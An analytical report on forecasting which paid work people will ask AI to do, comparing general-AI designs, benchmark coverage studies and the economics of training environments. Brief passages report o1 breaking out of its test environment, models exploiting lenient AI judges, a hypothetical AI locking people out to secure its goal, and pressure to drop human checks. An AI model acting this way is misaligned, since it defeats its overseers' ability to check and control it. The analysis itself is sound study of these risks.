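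If the developer needs a single set of weights, the forecaster can average the scenarios' weights by how likely each scenario seems. If the scenarios in the table have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, in that order, software repair gets 52%, record-keeping 32% and new work 16%. But record-keeping has the same weight in this average as it does if relative prices don't change, and the average doesn't show that it could be anywhere from 4% to 50%. The forecaster should therefore show the separate scenarios next to the average.

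The forecaster can revise the probabilities after the first large price cut. If the price of software repair halves relative to record-keeping, its relative quantity should rise by about 41% if the elasticity is 0.5, and quadruple if it is 2. The forecaster can use usage records to see which elasticity is closer. But AI usually gets better as well as cheaper, and better work also attracts requests, so the comparison should include only repairs that the older system could already do well.

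## System designs that follow from different task forecasts

Two developers can agree on every weight in a forecast and still build different systems, because the weights show only how much legal or clerical work to expect, not whether it will arrive as separate documents or as a year-long job, whether buyers want advice or action, or whether there are enough examples to train on. Researchers who made different assumptions on these points have proposed very different kinds of general AI.

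### Nilsson's educable worker

Nilsson based his employment test on the assumption that a general AI will face thousands of different jobs, so he wanted educable systems instead of a separate program for each job. Adams and colleagues quote him as saying that such a system would start with few built-in capabilities, which had to include the ability to improve through learning.

Whether a large number of jobs favors an educable system over special-purpose programs depends on costs. Suppose a special-purpose program costs $20 million per job, while an educable system costs $10 billion to build and $2 million per job to teach. The educable system saves $18 million on each job, so it recovers its building cost after about 556 jobs. For the 1,500 jobs on Nilsson's list, it would cost $13 billion instead of $30 billion. For GDPval's 44 occupations, it would cost more than ten times as much as separate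 programs. The case for an educable system is therefore weaker if a forecast concentrates demand in a few fields, or if evidence shows that each new job is expensive to teach.

An educable system doesn't have to learn everything itself. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) predicted that general programs would use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. A bookkeeping AI could use a spreadsheet for the arithmetic and learn only which figures to enter.

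The job list supports building a general system more strongly than it supports education as the way to build one. In his 2008 lecture, Nilsson listed educating simple, childlike programs as one of six approaches AI researchers had tried, alongside imitating the brain and simulating evolution. He wrote on his slide that we'll have to wait and see which will succeed.

Because Nilsson's list includes manual jobs, a system that passes the whole test needs a body. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* also draws on the list, and suggests that if machines become better than people at every job, they should be given minds different enough from ours that their relative strengths differ. Suppose a machine can draft 100 contracts or make 20 care visits in a day, and a person can draft one contract or make five visits. Although the machine is better at both tasks, both sides can gain if the person makes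 the visits. But this comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the visits will pay enough to live on.

### School as the route to work

Jobs are a poor guide for a half-finished system because it would fail nearly all of them. Adams and colleagues accepted Nilsson's goal but placed it at the adult end of a map of child development, with easier milestones before it. They wanted to avoid systems like IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011 but would have needed substantial reprogramming to work in insurance or a call centre.

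One milestone is to learn unfamiliar video games using only the picture, the sound and the controls, with the score as a reward. Another is a preschool, real or virtual, where the AI plays with blocks and balls and talks with people. In a third, the AI joins a real high school class as an avatar on a large screen. Hidden staff can handle speech and gesture recognition if necessary, so that researchers can study learning before they have solved perception. The AI is graded on its academic progress and its approach to problems, and possibly on whether its presence helps the other students learn. The coffee test, held in a stranger's home, is another milestone.

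A developer can cheat on a long list of tests by writing a narrow program for each one and adding a simple switch to choose among them. Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement". They therefore recommend a few dozen related, fairly broad tasks in a setting the developer hasn't seen, such as an arbitrary preschool. Such tests favour systems that learn from teachers and adapt to new surroundings over systems that already know a profession.

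The roadmap allows AI to acquire abilities in a different order from a child, but its milestones help predict work only if progress at school is a sign of progress towards adult jobs. AI could become good at adult work while remaining bad at things children find easy. In 2026, an OpenAI model solved open mathematics problems, while the agents in the Remote Labor Index were still bad at opening a 3D file and looking around. A developer who waited for AI to succeed at preschool tasks would have missed a great deal of progress.

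### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from the services people value AI for, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. Because no single service needs every ability, he expects general AI to take the form of many systems that together cover the whole range of tasks. He calls this model comprehensive AI services. Each system typically delivers a limited result with limited time and resources.

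The collection stays general because one of its services is developing new services. If a customer asks for a new service, development systems define what it should do, build it from existing components where possible, test it, and improve it after release. This resembles the big switch statement, except that Drexler's design can add a new program when none of the existing ones fits.

A system with a limited task can have broad knowledge. To translate well, it may need facts about medicine, law and history, but it only has to produce a translation. Drexler also thinks optimising a system for such a task makes it less likely to do other things, because off-task activity wastes resources.

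Systems can also learn from each other's experience. In Drexler's example of self-driving cars, a fleet of N vehicles gathers experience N times as fast as one vehicle, and the training cost per vehicle falls by a factor of N. Sharing experience also reduces the need for supervision. If a kind of agent has to ask a person for advice the first time it meets each of 1,000 unusual situations, 10,000 agents that share what they learn would need an average of 0.1 consultations each.

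This design makes oversight easier because developers can test components separately, compare competing proposals, and use independent systems to look for faults. But separate demands don't imply separate systems if one general model can provide all the services more cheaply, or if people want work that falls between the services, such as the accountant noticing that a forecast contradicts last month's audit. Drexler himself sees no clear boundary between safe services and risky agents. He warns that connected services could behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that people may deliberately build systems with open-ended goals, such as making money.

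### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that buyers will prefer systems that act on their own. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI", which would give people information and leave the action to them, as Google Maps suggests routes without driving. The argument challenges any design that requires a person to approve every step. It is not a direct argument against Drexler's services, which can include agents that act within limits.

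The main economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an instant AI can only double the speed:

maximum speed-up = 1 / share of time the person still takes

The same limit applies to office work. In GDPval, checking an AI's attempt takes an expert about 27% as long as doing the task, so even a perfect, instant AI would speed up the work only 3.7 times if the expert kept checking. If 39% of the AI's attempts are usable and the expert redoes the rest, checking takes up 31% of the expert's time. At a success rate of 90%, it takes up 73%, so skipping the checks becomes more tempting as the AI improves.

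Human checking may also become less useful. Gwern describes contests in which people and chess programs played as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern adds that agents should be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to examine, run an experiment or spend longer on a hard question. An agent can always choose just to answer, so in principle it can match any tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

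On this forecast, a developer should prioritize an AI's ability to act, gather information and work reliably without supervision. Gwern allows that regulation or fear of a rare disaster could still keep people involved. Drexler expects competition to push people to hand over tactical decisions to AI, because speed matters there, but sees much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, which are slower and have higher stakes. For example, a law firm might let an AI file routine papers on its own but gain little from letting it decide whether to settle a lawsuit.

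### Ngo's two routes

A developer who knows exactly which jobs people will want done may still be unable to train a system for them directly. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo distinguishes between systems that do many tasks well because developers optimised them for each one and systems that can learn new tasks with little or no task-specific training. He compares the first approach to electricity, a general technology that engineers still had to adapt to each use.

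Ngo's main example of a job unsuited to the task-by-task route is running a company. A chief executive sets strategy, hires people and gives speeches, and each decision depends on the industry, the competitors, the government and the company's own culture. Developers can't simulate all this as easily as they can a game, and they have few real examples to train a system on. If 500 large companies each keep a chief executive for five years, they produce about 100 completed terms a year. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, can need billions of steps even for much simpler tasks.

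Ngo therefore expects developers to train AI systems on other tasks with plenty of data and to rely on the transfer of skills such as planning and learning. People became good at running companies through similar transfer, since they had no practice at it during evolution or childhood. Language models were an early sign that this could work, because training them to predict text also made them useful for many other language tasks.

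If this is right, paid work can predict what people will ask a system to do, even if it is a bad guide to what the system should be trained on. A developer who expects demand for management might do better to train a system on following instructions in simulated worlds than on the few available records of managers. The argument would fail if the skills didn't transfer well enough, or if developers found a cheap way to create realistic practice for the job itself. Ngo doesn't rule out direct training for such jobs, but expects general training to produce systems that can do them sooner.

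### Yudkowsky's task-directed AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, starts from tasks that people choose for the AI rather than from future market demand. He proposes a system he calls task-directed AGI, which carries out a series of human orders, each limited in scope. It could finish each order within a limited region of space and time, using limited effort. His examples include curing cancer without harming the patients or causing other side effects.

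The advantage is safety. The developers can consult the AI before and after each task, and it needs only enough ability for the tasks they have chosen. Describing a safe way to complete one task may also be easier than describing everything that people value.

A limited goal doesn't by itself keep an AI from taking extreme measures. Suppose an AI scores 1 if a reservoir is clean by Friday and 0 otherwise. A system that maximises its expected score still gains by raising its chance of success from 99.99% to 99.999%, perhaps by locking everybody out of the area. Yudkowsky's design priorities therefore include keeping side effects small and stopping when a result is good enough.

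This design depends on finding tasks that are limited but important enough to justify building such a powerful system, and on the developer's willingness to refuse other work. If competitors earn more by selling systems that do whatever customers ask, a developer who needs the money may gradually add tasks until the system is barely limited.

### Comparing the designs

Not every proposal discusses every feature, so some entries in this table are inferences from the tasks it assumes:

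| Design | Breadth | Autonomy | Length of task | Physical ability | Learning on the job | Ease of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educable worker | Thousands of jobs | Like an employee's | Up to a whole job | Needed for many jobs | Essential | Similar to managing staff |
| School roadmap | A child's abilities, then an adult's | Grows with ability | From one lesson to years of school | Needed for some tests | Essential | Easier in class than at work |
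| AI services | Broad together, limited separately | Limited to the service | Usually bounded | Only for some services | Shared through central updates | Relatively easy, part by part |
| Autonomous agents | Whatever buyers want | High | As long as the goal takes | Where action requires it | Very useful | Hard |
| Transfer from other tasks | Very broad | High in jobs such as chief executive | Up to years | Not central | Fast adaptation | Hard to test for every new job |
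| Task-directed AGI | A few chosen problems | Limited, with consultation | Ends with the task | Depends on the problem | Only as much as the task needs | A main aim of the design |

### One office job, forecast in two ways

A lettings manager might look after 200 flats for $60,000 a year, or about $30 an hour. One forecaster expects people to ask an AI to write the manager's leases, rent notices, letters to tenants and monthly reports. Another expects the owner to ask an AI to keep the flats let, repaired and within the law for a year. Both forecasters can give the job the same weight, because its pay is the same under either forecast.

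Suppose the job requires 1,000 documents a year, each of which takes an hour to write and 15 minutes to check. If 95% of the AI's documents are usable and the manager rewrites the rest, the manager spends 300 hours a year on them instead of 1,000. A system for this work needs to write well, get the law right and cost little. It doesn't need much memory if each request comes with the right files.

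A system responsible for the flats also has to notice when a renewal letter is due even if nobody has asked for one, remember what it promised a tenant in March, and know which repairs it may pay for. Its mistakes can spread, since a wrong date in January may appear in every later notice. If a year's work takes 1,000 steps and the system gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance of a year without a mistake is 37%. Raising that chance to 90% would require an error rate of no more than about one step in 9,500. No human manager is that reliable, but people notice and correct many of their mistakes. The developer should therefore work hard on helping the system find and undo its own errors, as well as on improving its first attempts.

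The two systems also need different training. If 10,000 managers shared their records, they would supply 10 million documents a year, most of which would each take an expert only minutes to mark, but only 10,000 results for a whole year's management. Pooling experience, as Drexler recommends, produces more results, but each still takes a year. The developer may have to simulate the year, with a broken boiler in one month and a tenant who stops paying in another, or rely on skills the system learned elsewhere, as Ngo expects.

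The owner's interests are hardest to judge in the case of oversight. Checking every document takes 250 hours a year. Approving 60 major decisions at half an hour each and reviewing the accounts for two hours a month would take only 54, saving $5,880 at $30 an hour. If one serious mistake, such as an unlawful eviction, costs $20,000, the lighter oversight saves money only if it raises the yearly chance of such a mistake by less than 29 percentage points. An owner who also considers the tenants would presumably accept a much smaller risk.

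Wage data can't show which forecast is right. The owner pays the manager a salary, which suggests that the owner wants somebody to take responsibility. But if the manager keeps the job and uses AI for help, most requests to the AI will still be for documents.

### Which assumptions held by 2026

Developers got breadth mainly from general models, as Nilsson and Ngo expected. Drexler conceded much of this after the release of GPT-4, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023). He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but found that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. That finding also weakened his argument that a single general system would be more complex to build.

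Drexler's assumption about demand has held up better than his assumption about how AI systems would be built. Most people still ask for help with separate tasks, and Drexler points out in his update that general ability makes it easier to adapt a model to a narrow role. Developers also combine models with other components. The second AI that criticised drafts in the Remote Labor Index resembles Drexler's adversarial checks, and the agents' use of professional software fits Nilsson's 1995 prediction.

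There was also demand for AIs that act. By June 2026 Codex was producing more output than ChatGPT, although output exaggerates how often people use agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. It also argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more agentic anyway. For example, OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But most of what people ask ChatGPT for outside work is information that a tool AI could provide.

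The evidence for Gwern's claim that acting makes a system more intelligent is mixed. Drexler notes in his update that language models acquired broad knowledge and skills with little or no learning through action, which is evidence against the claim. However, agents that can search for information and test their own code now do much of the hardest work.

Ngo's assumption about transfer held for a wide range of office tasks, but no result so far shows that it holds for running a company. Even on individual assignments, no model has met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. Developers also train models on workplace tasks rather than relying on transfer alone.

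Learning on the job is the part of Nilsson's design furthest from being realised. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in 2025. A product can save notes and show them to the model in the next session, but this is closer to giving a temporary worker a handover file every morning than to teaching an employee. A good file may be enough for the lettings manager's documents. To manage the flats for a year, the system would also have to learn which details belong in the file.

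Developers have mostly chosen to accept almost any request and block some in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, whereas Yudkowsky proposed choosing a few problems and refusing the rest. Physical work is harder to judge, because GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, GDPx and Epoch's staff tasks all test work done on a computer. A system could do well on all four and still be unable to wash the dishes, one of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

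## Which paid work developers train and test for

A developer who trusts the paid-work proxy should put the most effort into work with the largest wage bills. AI companies rarely publish the mix of tasks they train on, so researchers have looked at public benchmarks instead. Benchmarks are indirect evidence about training, but a developer who wants a good score has a reason to train on similar problems. Two studies from 2026 matched benchmarks to US jobs, and they seem to disagree about whether benchmark builders focus on work with large wage bills.

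### Two counts of what benchmarks cover

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 problems. Each benchmark had to let the AI act step by step in an interactive setting, such as a web browser, and at least some of its problems had to resemble work. The comparison with the labour market had three steps:

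1. They drew problems from each benchmark in small batches until new batches added little variety. This left 10,288 problems.
2. They asked GPT-5 to match each problem to job families, occupations and tasks in O*NET, and separately to skills, such as getting information.
3. They compared each field's share of the problems with its share of US employment and wages.

Two people checked the matches for 90 of the problems. Agreement was about 91% for fields and 89% for skills.

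Computing and mathematics, mostly programming, dominated the benchmarks, although Wang and colleagues put the field at only 7.6% of US employment. That figure may be too high, which would make the mismatch even larger. The other counts cited above are 3.5% and 4%, and O*NET splits some official occupations into several, so a researcher who matches the two lists can easily count the same workers twice.

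Some fields that people mostly work in on computers got very little attention:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Test-builders covered skills just as unevenly. They mostly tested getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of US employment when each job is weighted by how much it relies on the skill. They largely neglected interacting with other people, which nearly every job requires.

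Having more problems doesn't make a benchmark broader. SWE-bench, a popular test of software repair, has 2,294 problems but reached only three of the 23 job families. GDPval reached 11 with 220 problems, and all 43 benchmarks together reached 13.

Wang and colleagues conclude that "methodological convenience" explains the pattern better than employment or economic value does. In their view, test-builders prefer fields where they can easily write the instructions and verify the answers. This is plausible, but they are inferring motives from counts that would look similar if test-builders chose the work they knew best.

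The other study is Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026. Mercor also had a language model match benchmark problems to O*NET tasks, and counted a task as covered if at least five problems matched it. Its 29 benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. These tasks belonged to 208 of 923 occupations, including 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics but 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education. Mercor used the time shares from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues to estimate that Americans spend about 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

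Mercor has a commercial interest in this result because it can sell tests to AI companies if they decide that more jobs need them. Its chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that Mercor helps AI companies train and evaluate models, has more than five million experts in its network, and recently raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

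The 90% also overstates the gap for a developer whose AI does only intellectual work, because it includes hours spent lifting patients and cooking food. Mercor points out that an incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look too low, and that it left out benchmarks on which the best models already score near the maximum. Coverage can also look too high, because an occupation counts as covered if a single task has five problems. Five of seven legal occupations meet that threshold, but this is little evidence of how much of a lawyer's work the benchmarks include.

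### Convenience or money?

Mercor found that among tasks with similar exposure to AI, benchmarks were more likely to cover those in occupations with larger wage bills. For example, they covered many of lawyers' exposed tasks but barely any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks. This suggests that test-builders favor work on which employers spend more in total.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Mercor chose benchmarks for their economic relevance and limited how many it took from each job family, partly to offset the excess of software problems. Suppose management, software and law have wage bills of $400 billion, $200 billion and $100 billion, and benchmarks contain 60, 900 and 20 problems from them. Software has by far the most problems, although its wage bill is only half of management's. If a researcher limits software to one benchmark with 30 problems,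 the counts become 60, 30 and 20, and fields with larger wage bills have more problems.

Both findings could therefore be right. Test-builders may choose software over management because it is more convenient, but within law they may write problems based on lawyers' work rather than court clerks' because there is more money in it.

The relation with wages is still weaker evidence about developers in general than it appears. Mercor's benchmarks are among the 29, and they test well-paid work such as investment banking, law and consulting. The language model may also be biased towards familiar occupations. For example, it might match a problem about preparing a court filing to a lawyer's task and miss the legal secretary who would usually do part of the work.

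### How a job becomes a training environment

Public benchmarks show only part of what developers do. They also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces or problems in which a model practises and earns rewards for success. Turning a job into one usually takes four steps:

1. A professional chooses a task from the job and supplies the files it needs.
2. The professional writes criteria for judging the result.
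3. Engineers copy the software the job requires, such as an email account or an accounting program, so that mistakes do no harm.
4. The model attempts the task many times. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

Benchmarks of office work share a common structure. According to Epoch AI, Mercor's APEX-Agents, for example, gives an agent documents, spreadsheets, email, chat, a calendar, and tasks that would take a professional about 1.8 hours. An expert writes one to ten pass-or-fail criteria for each task, about four on average, and a language model judges whether the agent's work meets them.

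Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* ranks models by the average share of criteria they meet. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, but the share of tasks it completes in full could be much lower. If every task had four criteria and the model had an independent 75.5% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all four on about 32% of tasks (0.755 to the fourth power). It would complete 75.5% of tasks if it always met either all four criteria or none.

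Developers face the same choice between all-or-nothing scoring and partial credit when they set rewards. A model that almost never meets all four criteria learns little from an all-or-nothing reward, because nearly every attempt scores zero. Partial credit lets the model learn from attempts that meet some of the criteria, but it also rewards flawed work, such as a tidy tax return with the wrong total.

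People are now paid to write and judge these tasks. One advert, Mercor's *Business Domain Expert*, offers $60 to $80 an hour to 25 professionals in administration, marketing, human resources and accounting. Each does one task and then ranks five AI attempts at it. Mercor reports paying its experts $4 million a day. At $70 an hour, that would pay for about 57,000 hours of work, or about 7,000 people working eight hours each.

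Other companies specialise in simulated workplaces. Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026). Plato checks whether an agent followed the rules as well as whether the result is right, which makes it harder for the agent to earn rewards by cheating. Mercor bought a similar company, Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

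Mechanize has the most ambitious long-term goal, "the full automation of valuable work across the economy", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Tamay Besiroglu founded the company in 2025 with Erdil and Barnett, who argue that AI companies should automate whatever work earns the most pay. But Mechanize started with software engineering. Its agents add features, deploy programs and debug unfamiliar code, and an automatic system scores the results, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). In May 2026 it released a test that gives an agent 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, from scratch.

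Google wanted Mechanize's expertise and discussed paying more than $1.5 billion for a deal with the company, which had about 35 people, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). By 12 September, Google had completed a deal to hire Mechanize's staff, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026).

### Why easily checked work comes first

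Even a company that wants to automate the whole economy has a practical reason to begin with code. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result, which gives four kinds of work. The examples here are only illustrations:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial": a function with automatic tests | "Runaway risk": a contract whose flaws emerge years later |
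| **Hard to automate** | "Human artisan": repairing a boiler | "Pure tacit": calming a dispute between colleagues |

This explains the first popular uses of generative AI fairly well. People can judge a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds, so trying the AI takes almost no time or effort.

Cheap checking matters even more in training, because a user checks one answer while a developer has to score every attempt. If a developer trains a model on 1,000 tasks and lets it try each one 1,000 times, an automatic test that costs a cent per attempt would score all million attempts for $10,000. Expert checking, at GDPval's average of $86 per attempt, would cost $86 million and take 1.8 million hours, or about 900 years of full-time work for one person.

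A language model can check the work far more cheaply than an expert, but it makes mistakes that the model being trained can learn to exploit. For example, the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was too lenient with GPT-5.5, and a model rewarded by that judge could learn to make attractive pictures of badly built 3D objects. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* raises the more general concern that two AI systems are likely to share some blind spots.

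Specific criteria make work easier to check because "does the closing balance equal $41,200?" is easier to answer than "is this good accounting?" Companies like Mercor are therefore partly selling a way to check work more cheaply, and accounting shows how far this can extend beyond software. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark. Their average score was about 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

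But the same model scores 54.5% on the full accounting benchmark. The two scores may not be directly comparable, but the simplified tasks were clearly much easier for it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) likewise warns that high scores on tasks as self-contained as those in GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents would not mean that AI could do all the work of a digital profession.

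Some test-builders are now trying to include the messiness of real work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests tax work in 50 simulated settings with 1,789 files, in which records conflict and clients don't know what to ask. One client, Anna, moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, which would matter a lot if the sale fell through.

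A grader can check for that warning only because an expert thought of it in advance. Management is much harder to grade this way, because a good decision may mean noticing a problem that nobody wrote down, and the result may take years to appear.

### The case for putting software first

A developer could have better reasons than convenience for starting with software. Programmers are well paid, AI companies can use better coding agents in their own research, and coding has become one of the most lucrative uses of AI. Google was interested in Mechanize partly because it believed its own coding agents were behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which many businesses had adopted. So developers' focus on software doesn't by itself show that they ignore economic value. Their neglect of management is better evidence that they do, because managers' total pay is also large and their work is mostly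 digital.

Software skill can also carry over to other work. Wang and colleagues accept that people use software in a wide range of fields, so an AI that programs well could speed up work in many of them. An agent that can write a short program can merge 300 spreadsheets or find every invoice without a date, although neither task is part of a programmer's job. Debugging also teaches an agent to try something, read the error and try again, which is useful in most jobs.

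How much has to carry over depends on the forecast. In the invented economy, software repair gets 37% of the digital work by hours and record-keeping gets 63%. Suppose a month of software training raises success on software repair by 10 percentage points, and a month of record-keeping training does the same for record-keeping but doesn't help with software. If a fraction k of the software gain carries over to record-keeping, the gains in the overall score are

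software first = 0.37 × 10 + 0.63 × 10k

record-keeping first = 0.63 × 10

Training on software first is better if more than about 41% of the gain carries over to record-keeping. If record-keeping is so expensive to check that a month's budget buys only a 5-point gain, software is better even if nothing carries over, because training on it adds 3.7 points to the overall score and training on record-keeping adds 3.15. If the score is weighted by wages, software gets 64% of the weight and comes first whether or not record-keeping is expensive to check.

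Little public evidence shows how large k is. If skill in software carried over completely, the model that is best at software should also lead in most other fields. On GDPx, according to Kan and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon leads in software engineering, but Claude Opus 5.5 leads in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design, and GPT-6 Astra leads in materials science. This suggests that other training matters too, but the evidence is weak because Gemini's lead in software is small and the models differ in many ways besides how much software training they received.

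A developer could measure k more directly by training two copies of a model with the same budget, one on software and one on a mixture, and testing both on work that neither was trained on. k will probably differ between fields. Training on programming may help a lot with record-keeping but very little with persuading a supplier to deliver early. Wang and colleagues object that software benchmarks miss much of what is specific to other fields.

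### Work that probably gets too little training

The work most likely to be missing from developers' training and tests is digital, common and hard to check. It includes coordination, negotiation, teaching and much of management. Smaller office occupations with middling pay, such as legal secretary and court clerk, are probably missing too, because each has a small total wage bill and few test-builders think of it, even though much of the work should be fairly easy to check.

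Developers may train AI on work that no public benchmark tests. Mercor licenses more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 fields, and AI companies can commission others that never become public. Agents can also do poorly at skills that benchmarks test heavily. Getting information is one of the two skills tested most, yet Wang and colleagues found that agents struggle to find and retrieve it, and to coordinate with others. The agents did better at self-contained thinking and at producing work.

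Some training may be better done by the businesses that use AI. Foody distinguishes between knowing how to do a task and knowing how a particular company does it, given its systems, policies and standards. A general developer can teach an AI to process an expense claim, but not which claims one employer's finance director will reject. Foody expects companies to train open models on their own work, and Mercor would gain business if they did. Such training would help large employers more than a clinic with six staff, so general developers still have a reason to train for clerical work in small organisations.

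### Auditing a team's own task mix

A team can compare its training tasks with its forecast in much the same way as it compares AI usage. Suppose a team in the invented economy has 1,000 training tasks, of which 900 are software repair, 80 are record-keeping and 20 are household paperwork:

| Task | Share of forecast value | Share of training tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 51% | 90% | 1.8 |
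| Record-keeping | 28% | 8% | 0.3 |
| Household paperwork | 21% | 2% | 0.1 |

The team should also count attempts and spending. Because people have to mark the record-keeping tasks, the model might practise each one only ten times, compared with 1,000 times for each software task. Record-keeping would then make up 8% of the tasks but less than 0.1% of the practice on these two kinds of work.

If a language model sorts the tasks, people should check the small categories separately. Suppose 30 of 10,000 tasks are legal work. If the model mislabels 1% of the others as legal, it adds about 100 false matches, and the team will think it has about four times as much legal work as it does. A general check of 90 tasks could easily miss this.

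Wang and colleagues recommend assessing realism and partial progress as well as coverage. In their sample, 27% of problems required only one skill, and automatically generated problems were often simplified fragments of real work. A development team can therefore record how many skills each task needs, whether the agent has to ask anyone a question, and at which step it fails. A low score on managing a block of flats for a year is more useful if the team knows that the agent usually goes wrong when a tenant replies.

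The team should write down its reason for each low ratio. "The model already does this well", "software training covers it" and "checking costs too much" are legitimate reasons, but the first two are predictions the team can test. In the example, it could hold back 50 record-keeping tasks and pay experts to mark the model's attempts, at $86 each or $4,300 in total. If 45 attempts are usable, the team can reasonably keep the current mix. If only 20 are, software skill hasn't carried over well enough, and the team should buy more record-keeping tasks or find a cheaper way to mark them.
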